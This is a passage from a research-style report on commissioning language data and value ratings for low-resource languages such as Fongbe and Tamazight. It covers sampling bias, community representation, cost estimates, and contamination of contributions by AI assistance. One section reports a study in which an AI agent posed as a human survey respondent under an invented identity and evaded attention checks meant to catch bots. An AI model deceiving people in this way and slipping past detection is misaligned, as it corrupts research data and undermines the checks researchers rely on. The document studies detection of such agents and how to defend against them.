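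However, weighting down is right only for the national figure. In a single pooled reward model, it reduces the minority's influence back to 1%, so the extra recruitment is wasted unless the developer also uses the 385 people's ratings separately.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting works if contributors resemble the people in the same category who did not join. Suppose that 80% of a language's speakers are offline, and 70% of those think a young man should respect his father's wishes about marriage, while only 40% of the online speakers think so. The figure for all speakers is 64%. An online project will find about 40% whether it recruits a hundred people or a million. If men and women do not differ on the question, weighting for sex will leave the answer at about 40%.

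In *Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?*, Collins, Contreras and colleagues (2024) compared 31 surveys from nine low- and middle-income countries with large official household surveys to measure how far the samples differed from the population. Some surveys recruited people through Facebook, some dialled random phone numbers, some phoned people whom an earlier household survey had reached at home, and some interviewed people face to face. The table gives the average gap from the official surveys, in percentage points, after weighting.

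| Group | Share in household surveys | Facebook | Random dialling | Phone follow-up | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | −6 | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| Over 55 | 20% | −7 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Did not finish primary school | 27% | −25 | −7 | −1 | −10 |
| Post-secondary qualification | 17% | +47 | 0 | +6 | −3 |

People with primary schooling or less were the majority in every African country studied and in the Philippines, but they never exceeded 5% of a Facebook sample, including in the Philippines, where the sample had more than 650,000 responses. Weighting did not reduce the shortfall of the least educated in the Facebook samples, but it corrected most of the shortfall in the random-dialling samples.

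The face-to-face surveys missed more than a third of the people who had not finished primary school. The phone follow-ups came very close on this measure, though their schooling figures come only from Kenya.

Rosenzweig, Bergquist and colleagues (2025) viewed Facebook more favourably in *Survey sampling in the Global South using Facebook advertisements*. They bought advertisements targeted by combinations of region, sex and age in Mexico, Kenya and Indonesia, and weighted the results by schooling as well. The samples were still too educated, but the weights mostly moved them closer to the census and to face-to-face opinion surveys. The two studies probably differ because Rosenzweig and colleagues set quotas and had chosen countries with high literacy and wide phone access. In the University of Oxford's *New study shows Facebook ads offer affordable survey sampling*, the researchers warn that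 the method suits places with those advantages and a recent census.

Even there, the method had gaps. In Indonesia, nobody responded in 67 of the 272 categories the team had targeted, most of which were for people over 50. Weighting also distorted the Indonesian results of a famous experiment the team repeated. In it, people choose between a safe and a risky response to a disease, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. People normally prefer the risky option when they read about deaths. The unweighted Indonesian sample did too, but the older participants did not, and giving them more weight almost erased the effect. Weighting relies on participants being typical of the people in their group who don't take part, and these older participants probably weren't.

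The same pattern appears in more recent evidence from richer countries. Sen (2026), in *Nonprobability Surveys*, describes six American samples that the Pew Research Center weighted to the same population figures. The samples of people who had signed themselves up still had larger errors than those drawn from postal addresses.

Rising internet use may not be enough to make online samples representative. WageIndicator's *Web based data collection* (2013) found that web respondents in developing countries were younger and more educated than people interviewed in person, and that higher internet use only partly narrowed the gap. The evidence is old, but it fits what Rosenzweig and colleagues found in Mexico, where graduates were more common in their sample than among Facebook users.

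Commissioned data has two further filters that ordinary surveys lack. Contributors to written projects must be comfortable in the standard written form of their language, which excludes many fluent speakers of Tamazight or Joola. They must also be willing to work on AI. In PRISM, 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which recruited Prolific workers in several languages, notes that many of them are experienced at evaluating AI systems. Its researchers tried to balance schooling across languages but gave up, partly because Prolific has so few Chinese participants. *Who are the online panelists* found that members of online survey panels use social networks more and post more than other internet users. Censuses don't record how often people post, so researchers can't weight by it in the usual way.

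A commissioner can reduce these problems by changing how people take part. A rater who cannot read could listen to two answers over the phone and say which is better. Recontacting people from an earlier household survey would use the best-performing remote method in the table and bring in some people who would never look for such work, but it would still miss those without a phone.

### Who may speak for a community

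All of this assumes, as not everyone does, that a community's views are the sum of its members' views and that the best contributors are a group whose makeup matches the community's.

Survey researchers can generally judge whom their respondents represent. Afrobarometer's *AB25 the first quarter century of giving voice to African citizens* describes what they consider good practice. The organisation picks 1,200 to 2,400 people at random in each country and interviews them face to face in the language they choose, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points. The great advantage is that people can't volunteer, so a widow who distrusts researchers has the same chance of selection as the local activist. Random selection also lets anyone calculate how far off the results might be.

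Random selection needs a list or map of the population, which rarely exists for a language spoken across three borders and recorded in no census. Some of the people selected also refuse or are never at home. Lekalake (2025, *Breaking new ground*) found signs that phone interviews in South Africa reached groups that face-to-face interviewers struggle to contact or persuade. A random sample also gives people no say over the questions.

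Masakhane and Aya instead let anyone who speaks the language take part. Singh and colleagues deliberately opened Aya to people with no background in AI. The practical argument for this is strong, because many languages would have no data without volunteers. Volunteers may also be more candid. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), which discusses research on data annotation, reports that annotators in poorer countries who fear losing their pay suppress their own cultural views and guess what the client wants. It adds that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material. If paid workers fear losing their income, even a random sample of them might give answers that mostly reflect what they think an American company wants.

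But a contributor can be accurate without being typical. One knowledgeable volunteer can explain the Igbo new yam festival correctly, and it makes little difference that she volunteered. Her opinion on whether her sister should divorce, however, is only one person's, and people who give up their evenings for a language project may hold unusual views on family and tradition. When the data is about opinions, the survey researchers have the stronger argument.

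A third view is that some matters belong to the community, so its recognised representatives or elders should decide what to share with outsiders. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, published by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance in 2019, include the authority of Indigenous peoples to control data about them. Te Hiku Media's licence for Māori recordings rests on a similar idea. No single person can sign away a burial song, and a poll would give a teenager's guess about a rite the same weight as the account of the person who performs it. Representatives also remain answerable to their neighbours after the researchers have left.

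The usual objection to letting elders speak for a community is that they have interests of their own. On whether a daughter may choose her own husband, a council of older men is one side of the dispute, so its answer is not evidence of what the young women think. An outside commissioner also has to decide which leaders to recognise, and can easily pick those who agree with the commissioner. Defenders can fairly reply that communities have their own ways of challenging leaders and that outsiders who write a questionnaire are hardly neutral, but these points concern who should control a project.

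Separating these purposes reduces much of the disagreement. Representatives are the right people to ask for permission and for rules about sacred or private material. Volunteers can supply good language and expert knowledge. Only a representative sample can support a claim about what most speakers believe, and many projects don't have one.

### Disagreement inside groups

A single answer can hide a split within a community, no matter who speaks for it. Zhang and colleagues found such splits in all five countries they studied.

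A group label can be a weak or a strong predictor of someone's preferences. If 60% of group X and 40% of group Y prefer answer A, two random members of X agree 52% of the time, and a member of X agrees with a member of Y 48% of the time, so knowing someone's group hardly helps to predict their choice. In the earlier example of the young man and his father, 90% of the minority and 30% of the majority preferred the same answer. Two minority members agree 82% of the time and a mixed pair 34%, so the label is very informative. Distinguishing these cases requires several members of each group to rate the same items, as in Community Alignment.

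Standard categories can also miss the reason for a disagreement. For *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked annotators to reflect on how their position and experience affected their judgements, then interviewed some of them. People drew on several parts of their background at once, changed perspective and admitted doubt, none of which a box marked "female, 35 to 44" would record. Some found the exercise emotionally demanding, so a project that asks for this should protect people's anonymity and let them decline. Such accounts would also be hard to weight, since no census has matching figures.

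### When participation is token

Even a well-chosen and varied group of contributors may have no influence on the result. Kirk and colleagues call participation in this kind of work, including their own project, "thin" because the people whose feedback makes chatbots useful do not usually share in the profits. They argue that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard", and being heard depends on developers and regulators whom the researchers do not control.

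The objection is serious for anyone who justifies a commission as giving a community a voice. A company can collect 500 ratings from Santali speakers, put "shaped by 80 communities" in its announcement and train the model exactly as it would have anyway. Better sampling worsens this in one respect, because a representative sample makes the announcement more credible.

People who supply ratings without any further say still put evidence on record that researchers can use against a company that ignores it. Many may also prefer paid rating work over a seat on a committee. *The Consensus Trap* describes women in South Asia who do annotation work in secret to avoid conflict at home. A public role could be risky for them.

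A commissioner can check for tokenism by listing the decisions that contributors changed, such as a topic they added, a rule they rejected or a release they stopped. Masakhane's list would have at least one entry, because its members voted on the agendas of their weekly meetings. If a project's list is empty, the project has only bought data, which can be fair if it pays properly and does not claim to have consulted anyone.

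## Estimating how much data is needed and what it costs

Later training stages need less data than earlier ones. Pretraining takes millions of words in a language, while a few hundred or a few thousand prompt-answer pairs can be enough for a narrow purpose. When the data is meant to record opinions, the number of people matters more than the number of items.

### Text for pretraining

A low-resource language rarely has enough text to pretrain a model from scratch, so developers take a multilingual model and continue its pretraining on text in the language they want to add. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AfriqueLLM* with open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They pooled three collections of web text and accepted an African language only if it had at least 90 million tokens. Twenty languages qualified. Tswana had the least text, 92 million tokens, which the models trained on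 about four times.

The 90 million figure is a working rule, not a measured minimum. The next language down the list, Rundi, had 57 million tokens, so any cut-off between 57 and 92 million would have selected the same twenty languages.

A later run in the same project suggests that less data is enough. It added 30 languages that had not qualified earlier, and test questions existed for five of them: Luganda (42 million tokens), Lingala (24 million), Ewe and Wolof (18 million each) and Twi (11 million). A small model trained only on the original 20 languages averaged 32.0 out of 100 in these five, on tests that included translation, reading, general knowledge and school maths. After training on the new languages as well, it averaged 48.6 in the five, compared with 58.3 in the original 20. In maths, it remained much weaker in the five, scoring 21 compared with 34 in the original 20.

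The same run suggests that a commissioner can't rely on buying text in one language to improve a model's performance in another. The model averaged 32.3 in the five languages before any of this training, and training on 20 other African languages did not improve that average.

Yu and colleagues left five languages out of every version: Umbundu (541,000 tokens), Tamasheq in the Tifinagh script (401,000), Tumbuka (229,000), Nuer (224,000) and Chokwe (33,000). Assuming two tokens per word, as this section does throughout, the Chokwe text would fill about 40 printed pages.

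*BYOL*, which trained the Chichewa and Māori models, treats direct training on less than 5 million words (about 10 million tokens) as infeasible, because models trained on so little text write nonsense. It recommends instead translating the user's message into English, having an English-centred model answer it, and translating the answer back. For Inuktitut, spoken in the Canadian Arctic, this was about 14% more accurate than questioning the model directly. Inuktitut speakers can use a chatbot this way, but the answers come from a model working in English, and the method adds nothing of their views to it.

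Ten million tokens is therefore a reasonable lower target for a language with almost no text, and 90 million a comfortable one.

### Instruction, safety and preference data

After pretraining, removing bad examples can matter more than adding new ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, describes an experiment by Paul and colleagues. They translated preference data into Hindi with a large Llama model and filtered the results with automatic quality scores. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. Both sets were machine translations, so the experiment doesn't show how many human-written examples would give the same result.

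The review also describes ConsistentGuard, a guard model (a separate system that checks requests or answers for harm) that outperformed larger systems after training on only 1,000 samples. CultureGuard, by contrast, used 386,000 samples across nine languages. ConsistentGuard only had to make a narrow decision, and its training also rewarded it for reasoning through each case, so 1,000 examples would probably not teach a chatbot how to discuss marriage, debt and illness in a new culture.

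A commissioner can roughly estimate how much data is needed by listing the subjects it should cover. The Polish PLLuM project corrected its models' e-mail conventions with fewer than 100 good examples. If each of 40 subjects needed 100 examples, the total would be 4,000. Attitudes are harder to teach than punctuation, so it is better to treat the 4,000 as a first batch and test before paying for more.

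Estimates for ratings should start with the number of people. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 385 people from each group, however many answers each person rates.

### The price of an accepted item

Each item costs more than the wage for writing it, because someone has to review it, someone has to run the project, and some items will fail. A simple formula is

cost per accepted item = pay rate × time × (1 + review share) × (1 + overhead) / (1 − rejection rate).

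The review share is the time spent reviewing an item as a fraction of the time spent writing it, assuming reviewers and writers earn the same pay. Overhead is the cost of coordinators, software and payment fees as a fraction of wages.

Suppose that writers earn $10 an hour and take 12 minutes over each prompt-answer pair, review adds 50% to the cost of writing, overhead adds 40% to the combined cost of writing and review, and reviewers reject 20% of pairs. Each pair then costs $2.00 to write, $3.00 with review and $4.20 with overhead. Since only 80% of pairs are accepted, each accepted pair costs $4.20 / 0.8, or $5.25. A dataset as large as Aya's, with 204,114 pairs, would cost about $1.07 million.

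Pay varies more than any other term in the formula. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites public estimates of $1 to $50 an hour for annotation work and calculates that the median national minimum wage across 167 countries is $3.85 an hour. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed.

| Hourly pay | Cost per accepted pair | Cost of 204,114 pairs |
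|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.53 | $107,000 |
| $3.85 | $2.02 | $413,000 |
| $10 | $5.25 | $1.07 million |
| $50 | $26.25 | $5.36 million |

Review can take longer than the example allows. Mbaye and colleagues report that few speakers of Senegal's national languages follow the official spelling, so a reviewer may have to correct almost every line. If review takes as long as writing, the price rises from $5.25 to $7.00. Skipping review saves no money if the project then can't use the data. On Awal, the Tamazight platform, reviewers had validated only 34% of translations after 18 months. If Awal had paid its translators, each validated sentence would have cost almost three times as much as each submitted one.

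The formula includes payment for rejected work. Withholding that payment would lower the price only from $5.25 to $4.55, since reviewers still have to read everything, and it would shift the risk of an unclear guideline onto the writers. The rejection rate should also include items thrown out because a machine wrote them.

Ratings cost much less per item. PRISM's participants took 70 minutes on average, and the 1,396 who talked to the models rated 68,371 answers. At the same assumed $10 an hour, each person would earn $11.67 and the whole group about $16,300, or 24 cents per rated answer.

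The cost of reaching a small minority depends on how the project looks for its members. If a group makes up 1% of the population, paying 385 of its members for a session as long as PRISM's would cost about $4,500. A proportional sample that included that many members would need 38,500 people and cost about $449,000 in wages. A project with no list of the group's members could instead ask 38,500 people one short screening question, which at a minute each would take about 640 hours and cost $6,400.

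### What pretraining text would cost to write

If a writer produces 1,500 tokens an hour, or about 750 words, 90 million tokens take 60,000 hours, a year's full-time work for 33 people. At $10 an hour, wages come to $600,000 for one language, and the same allowances for review, overhead and rejection raise the total to $1.58 million.

Computing is cheap by comparison. The largest *AfriqueLLM* model trained for about 31 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that run cost about $6,000 for all 20 languages, though the experiments that led up to it cost more.

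Commissioning is more realistic at the lower target of ten million tokens, which would take about 6,700 hours to write, or $67,000 in wages before review. For a language like Chokwe, which has almost no existing data, that much text might turn a model that produces nonsense into one that speakers could use.

Recording speech can also reduce the price. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces 18,000 tokens an hour, 12 times as many as the writer above. If transcribing an hour of speech by hand takes another six hours, the rate falls to about 2,600 tokens per hour of work, which is still faster than writing. The rate improves further if transcribers correct a draft produced by a speech recogniser.

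### What the grants would buy

The grants for African languages are modest by these standards. HapaKenya reported that LINGUA Africa, the call that drew more than 800 applications, offered cash grants of $50,000 to $250,000, but the ceiling depended on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Maximum cash | Maximum computing credit |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developing models and benchmarks | $100,000 | $100,000 |
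| Applications in fields such as health care and farming | $250,000 | $400,000 |

Data creation has the lowest funding ceiling, even though it depends most on wages, and computing credit can't be used to pay writers. At $5.25 each, $50,000 buys about 9,500 prompt-answer pairs. The same money would pay for 5,000 hours of writing if none went to review, producing 7.5 million tokens, which is short of the lower pretraining target. A team with this budget would do better to commission pairs or ratings, unless its language has too little text for a model to use them yet.

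Even the larger grants are modest when divided among many languages. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months to develop language models and tools. If it were divided equally among the 50 languages in the Masakhane hub's programme, each would get just under $100,000. If the whole grant went to wages for writing, with nothing for models, tools or review, it would bring eight languages to 90 million tokens each.

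### Whether to pay contributors

Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers owe the people who write training text far more than they pay for computing. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of paying people to write each model's training text again. They assumed that people would write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn the median minimum wage of $3.85 an hour.

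Under these assumptions, a novel costs $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* costs $85,560, although its publisher spent about $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. Even at these low prices, the training text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. The text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers examined, and more than a full year's revenue for three.

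For commissioned data, the budget is the cost of producing the text, because nobody would have written it without being asked. Whether developers owe the cost of replacing text that already exists is more debatable. That cost can be much higher than the text's value to a model, and many people wrote their web pages for their own reasons and would have written them anyway. A developer who had to pay for every word would also use fewer words.

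Using volunteers removes most of the wage bill. Singh and colleagues say that Aya's contributors took part out of a sense of community, identity and social justice rather than for money. The project still had to pay for things such as its platform, professional editors for part of the test set, and gifts, some of which it could not send. Delivering one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294, enough to pay for 29 hours of writing at $10 an hour.

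Critics of unpaid work can point out that Aya's licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use, so its volunteers gave Cohere and its competitors data that would have cost about $1 million on the assumptions above. But the licence also lets the volunteers' own communities use the data. The Malagasy coordinator, for example, was planning hackathons to build voice tools for people who cannot read. Volunteers who understand that companies will profit, and contribute anyway, are not obviously being exploited. The case for unpaid work is much weaker if a company with a large budget asks for it mainly to save money.

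Unpaid work also affects whose values the data contains, because it favours people with spare time. A market trader who works 12 hours a day may have plenty to say about debt, but she is unlikely to spend her evenings writing about it for free.

Payment also creates an incentive to cheat. A writer who earns $2 for a pair that should take 12 minutes makes $10 an hour, while someone who pastes a chatbot's answer in one minute makes $120 an hour, more than 30 times the median minimum wage. The temptation is strongest when the commissioner pays strangers per item. A generous rate may also attract people who don't speak the language.

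Paying by the hour removes the reward for speed, but the commissioner then needs to know how long people worked. One solution is to pay for supervised sessions, which suits phone interviews and group recording days. Leaving people unpaid doesn't reliably prevent rushing, since Aya's points and leaderboard also rewarded volume.

On balance, paying contributors makes more sense when an outside organisation wants the data, particularly if it wants opinions from people who are not already enthusiasts. Volunteering makes more sense when the community runs the project and decides what happens to the data.

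### Cheap substitutes

Machine translation and text generated by a language model are substitutes that cost a tiny fraction of these prices. Both can add volume, so they compete most directly with commissioned pretraining text.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate English web pages and maths problems into 17 African languages. The resulting set has 324 million tokens, all but 16 million of them in those languages. They credit the translations, along with added maths and computer code, with improving their models, but the translations alone seem to have had little effect. In three of their comparisons, on two sizes of Gemma model, the training mixes differed only in whether they included the translated text. Ten of the 12 test scores changed by less than one point. The other two rose, by 1.5 points in general knowledge for the smaller model and 1.8 in maths for the larger one.

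*BYOL* went further in Chichewa and Māori. Besides translating English educational pages, it used a large language model to rewrite all the pretraining text, including text that people had originally written in these languages. The rewriting model made each human text clearer and better structured, and added to it. The finished models scored about 12% higher on average than strong multilingual models across 12 tests, so the method works for skills. But it is a poor way to preserve how speakers argue, digress or insult each other, because an outside model has replaced their wording with its own.

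Commissioners can also ask a language model for text. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested this for Hausa, which has about 80 million speakers, and Fongbe, a language of Benin with about two million. They sent 150 English prompts per language to GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. The prompts asked for six kinds of text, such as folktales, letters, recipes and conversations at a clinic or market. For one kind, the prompts set strict conditions, such as using no French.

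| | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| Usable words per request, GPT-4o Mini | 154.6 | 57.2 |
| Usable words per request, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini answers that software recognised as the right language | 100% | 53% |

GPT-4o Mini did best in Hausa with practical texts and dialogues. In Fongbe, it stayed in the language most often when prompts set strict conditions, and 88% of its answers to those prompts passed the language check. Software misidentified many of the other Fongbe answers as English, Yoruba or French, which suggests that the models mixed languages or drifted into related ones.

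In all, GPT-4o Mini produced 23,192 usable words of Hausa and 8,574 of Fongbe for less than 10 US cents. At that price, the 5 million words that *BYOL* sets as its minimum would cost less than $60 in Fongbe, compared with about $67,000 in wages for human writers. A project probably could not collect 5 million good words this way, because a model that keeps answering similar prompts is likely to repeat itself.

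It is also unclear how much of the text is good. Adjovi and colleagues counted an answer as usable if it had at least 20 tokens and software recognised the language, and no speaker judged the results. This matters particularly in Fongbe, where tone marks distinguish words such as *kó* ("harvest") and *kò* ("build"). The software checked how often tone marks appeared but could not check whether they were correct. Paying speakers to check a sample would cost far more than generating the text, and a commissioner should budget for it before using any of the text for training.

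Text generated by a model would be weak data on Fongbe speakers' values even if its Fongbe were flawless. The model can recombine the data its developers collected, but it can't reproduce a Beninese fisherman's views on his brother's debts unless someone has already written something like them. The opinions it produces by default would fill the gaps, and the new data would pass them on as if Fongbe speakers held them.

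Translated text has a similar limitation, because its topics and judgements come from the people who wrote the original. Lemofouet and colleagues report that translation often changes the meaning of harmful requests that combine several elements, so safety systems miss them. Adding simple translations to the training data for LionGuard 2, a system that moderates content in Singapore, made it perform worse. In Hausa, an open OpenAI model described toxic local products as safe for people. Someone who lives where those products are sold could have written the missing warning in a few minutes, for about $5 at the rates above.

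## Keeping AI-written material out of the contributions

Paying people for writing or ratings doesn't guarantee that they did the work without AI. The contamination rate is the share of accepted contributions that are AI-assisted. The damage depends on this rate and on what the AI did, so a commissioner has to decide which kinds of help to ban.

### Four kinds of help

Suppose a project in Benin asks Fongbe speakers to advise a man whose brother has not repaid a loan.

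A contributor who submits a chatbot's reply gives the project the chatbot's advice, such as to talk calmly and agree a written repayment plan. There might be nobody in Benin who would say that, but a developer who trains on the reply will treat it as a Fongbe speaker's view. If the chatbot writes poor Fongbe, the developer's model will also learn bad grammar.

The harm from machine translation depends on who wrote the original. A contributor who runs an English advice column through a translator submits the columnist's judgement in Fongbe. Another contributor, who went to school in French, might write her own advice in French and have software translate it. The opinion is still hers even if the Fongbe is bad, so the project could keep the French original as data on values and leave the translation out of its language data.

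A rater can ask a chatbot which of four answers is best and click on that one, or have an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, complete the whole session. A rating consists only of a judgement, so a delegated rating contains nothing the project wanted, and it has no wording for a reviewer to examine. Since models usually write the answers that raters compare, the project can end up with one model's rating of another model's text.

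AI polishing is the hardest case to judge. A contributor may write "he's your brother, forget the money", ask a chatbot to polish it, and get back a paragraph about healthy boundaries. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes help that changes only the surface of an answer from help that shapes how a person arrives at it. The second kind leaves data that looks human but carries the model's distortions. Restoring missing tone marks is surface help, but asking a chatbot to "make this better" probably isn't.

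### How often contributors on paid panels use AI

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, to summarise research abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier that detects AI text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to other work.

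In July 2023, a larger team including the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model when nobody told them not to (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). The summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the others (40% against 31%) but were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity. This is awkward for anyone buying value data, because a reviewer would probably prefer the answers that reduce its variety.

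Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether AI could replace the contributor entirely by building an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini that answers surveys under an invented identity. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also matched its answers to its identity, giving the correct capital for 95.5% of American states when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% when posing as someone who had not finished high school.

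The agent was less convincing on one scale that measures people's appetite for chaos. It never agreed with two of the statements, probably because of the model's safety training, Westwood thinks. He could remove the effect by editing the agent's instructions, but a rater who hands the task to a chatbot won't do that. Ratings produced this way will therefore tend to miss views that models avoid endorsing, some of which may be common in a particular community.

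Westwood's experiment tested what an agent can do and did not estimate how many are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he treats three cases as one: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that fill in a survey once somebody gives them the link, and agents that remain undetected in a managed panel. They also point out that he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

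*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for AI agents among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of the responses in 12 samples looked automated, compared with about 16% on MTurk. The MTurk responses were so poor that Gordon suspects they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific funded the work, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't test its detection tool.

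Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published the materials for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched in person, and only five proved useful. Of the people they watched, 2.4% failed at least one of these five, compared with 6.0% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41.0% on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Some of the failures will be people who pasted text or looked up answers, rather than AI agents.

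Their survey also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, with higher ratings meaning more acceptable. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. Without the flagged respondents, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person figure. Contamination seems to have shifted the measured opinion, although some of the flagged respondents may be real people who use AI and sincerely approve of it.

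The most direct evidence of how often online workers submit AI-assisted answers comes from their own chatbot records. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. It counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT's visible output answered a question or contributed materially to the answer, whether or not the study allowed it. Only 1.00% of submissions were assisted, and the rate did not rise over that period, though 68.4% of the workers had made at least one assisted submission.

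Contributors use chatbots for more than essays. Of the AI-assisted submissions, 52.6% involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55.1% contained AI-supplied answers about attitudes, preferences or evaluations. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions banned AI and a payment decision existed.

The 1% figure could be too low, because the team saw only ChatGPT histories and 76.5% of the people who donated them used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. It is probably too low for commissioned writing, because writing a good prompt and a full answer is more like the summarising task, where about a third of workers used AI, than like a typical online survey. Sehgal and colleagues also found that AI assistance was more common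 in studies that lasted longer or paid more.

### Evidence from low-resource languages

All these figures come from commercial panels of mostly English-speaking workers. Comparable measurements from low-resource language projects seem very rare, if any exist.

Aya's ban on chatbot text did not cover edits, which make up almost a third of the dataset, even though chatbots can easily do editing work such as adding detail to a short answer. Singh and colleagues list seven limitations of the dataset, none of which is chatbot use.

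Awal, the Tamazight platform, openly offers contributors machine-translated drafts, which they must correct before submitting. Öktem and Boudichat don't say how many translations began that way. They also suggest giving people AI-generated text to translate, since many contributors don't know what to write about. Speakers would then word the Tamazight sentences entirely themselves, but the topics and opinions would come from a model.

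Speakers of such languages may also use AI without intending to cheat. Many Tamazight speakers are ashamed of their spelling, so a tool that is supposed to correct it would appeal to them.

Reviewers can spot AI-written text more easily in languages that chatbots write badly. Adjovi and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o Mini switched languages from one sentence to the next. The rate ranged from 0.25 to 0.66 in Fongbe, depending on the kind of text, compared with at most 0.16 in Hausa. A Fongbe reader would recognize much of that output immediately, but a Hausa reader might not. As models get better at these languages, cheating will become more tempting and harder to detect.

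### What contamination does to the data

A detector reduces contamination less than its catch rate suggests. Suppose a project receives 1,000 submissions, 30% of them AI-assisted, and its detector catches 70% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones. The project would accept 90 assisted and 665 genuine submissions, so the assisted share would fall from 30% to about 12%, a reduction of about 60%.

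- Of 300 assisted submissions, it rejects 210 and lets 90 through.
- Of 700 genuine submissions, it rejects 35 and lets 665 through.

The project accepts 755 submissions, of which 90, or about 12%, are AI-assisted. In general, if p is the share of submissions that are assisted, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of genuine submissions it wrongly rejects, then

contamination rate = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

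The same detector gives very different results at other starting rates.

| AI-assisted before screening | AI-assisted among accepted | Genuine work among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 88% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 39% |
| 30% | 11.9% | 14% |
| 80% | 55.8% | 2% |

At the 1% rate of AI assistance that Sehgal and colleagues measured, the project would discard about 50 genuine submissions to catch seven assisted ones, so almost nine in ten rejections would be unjust. An 80% rate is also plausible. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that more than 80% of survey answers on MTurk showed signs of AI assistance, compared with fewer than 10% on Prolific. With that much contamination, the project should recruit elsewhere instead of buying a better detector.

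Wrong rejections may also affect some groups more than others. If the detector flags formal, textbook-like prose as machine-written, it will reject older teachers' writing more often than anyone else's, and the project will lose a group it may have struggled to recruit.

With ratings, the main damage is that delegation pulls the result towards the model's opinion. Suppose 60% of a group favour an answer, a quarter of the raters delegate, and the model picks that answer 20% of the time. The measured share is

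0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 45% + 5% = 50%.

A clear preference now appears as an even split. The error is 10 points, twice the margin of error for a sample of 385 people, and recruiting more people does not reduce it if they delegate to AI at the same rate. If only 1% delegated, the measured share would be 59.6%.

Training can magnify such an error. If 60% of ratings favour one answer, the Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If only 50% do, the two answers score the same. Suppose a language model originally gives each answer half the time and, as in the earlier example of the young man and his father, the penalty weight β is 0.1. Training on the honest ratings would make it give the favoured answer about 98% of the time, while training on the contaminated ones would leave it at 50%.

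A commissioner can estimate the possible damage before collecting anything by having several popular chatbots rate the items. The results show roughly how often a rating delegated to a chatbot would agree with each answer. If the chatbots already choose as the community does, delegation won't shift the average much, but it will still hide disagreement among community members. Items on which chatbots and a few trusted speakers disagree need the most protection.

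AI-written material also comes disproportionately from a few people. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 5% of workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have fallen from 1.00% to 0.40%. A project with a large panel can therefore remove much of this material by finding a few people. In a small language, one such person can write much or all of the data. Two of Aya's languages had only one writer each, so their data would be either almost free of AI text or full of it.

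### Safeguards and the people they shut out

No safeguard covers all four kinds of help, and most of them make participation harder for somebody.

| Safeguard | What it mainly stops | What can get past it | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | Use by people who thought it was allowed | Deliberate use | Few people, though nervous writers may give up |
| Disabled pasting | Quick copying from a chatbot | Retyping, and agents that type | People who draft offline or paste letters their keyboard lacks |
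| Typing records | Pasted text and automated typing | Text copied out by hand; delegated clicks | People who dictate or object to monitoring |
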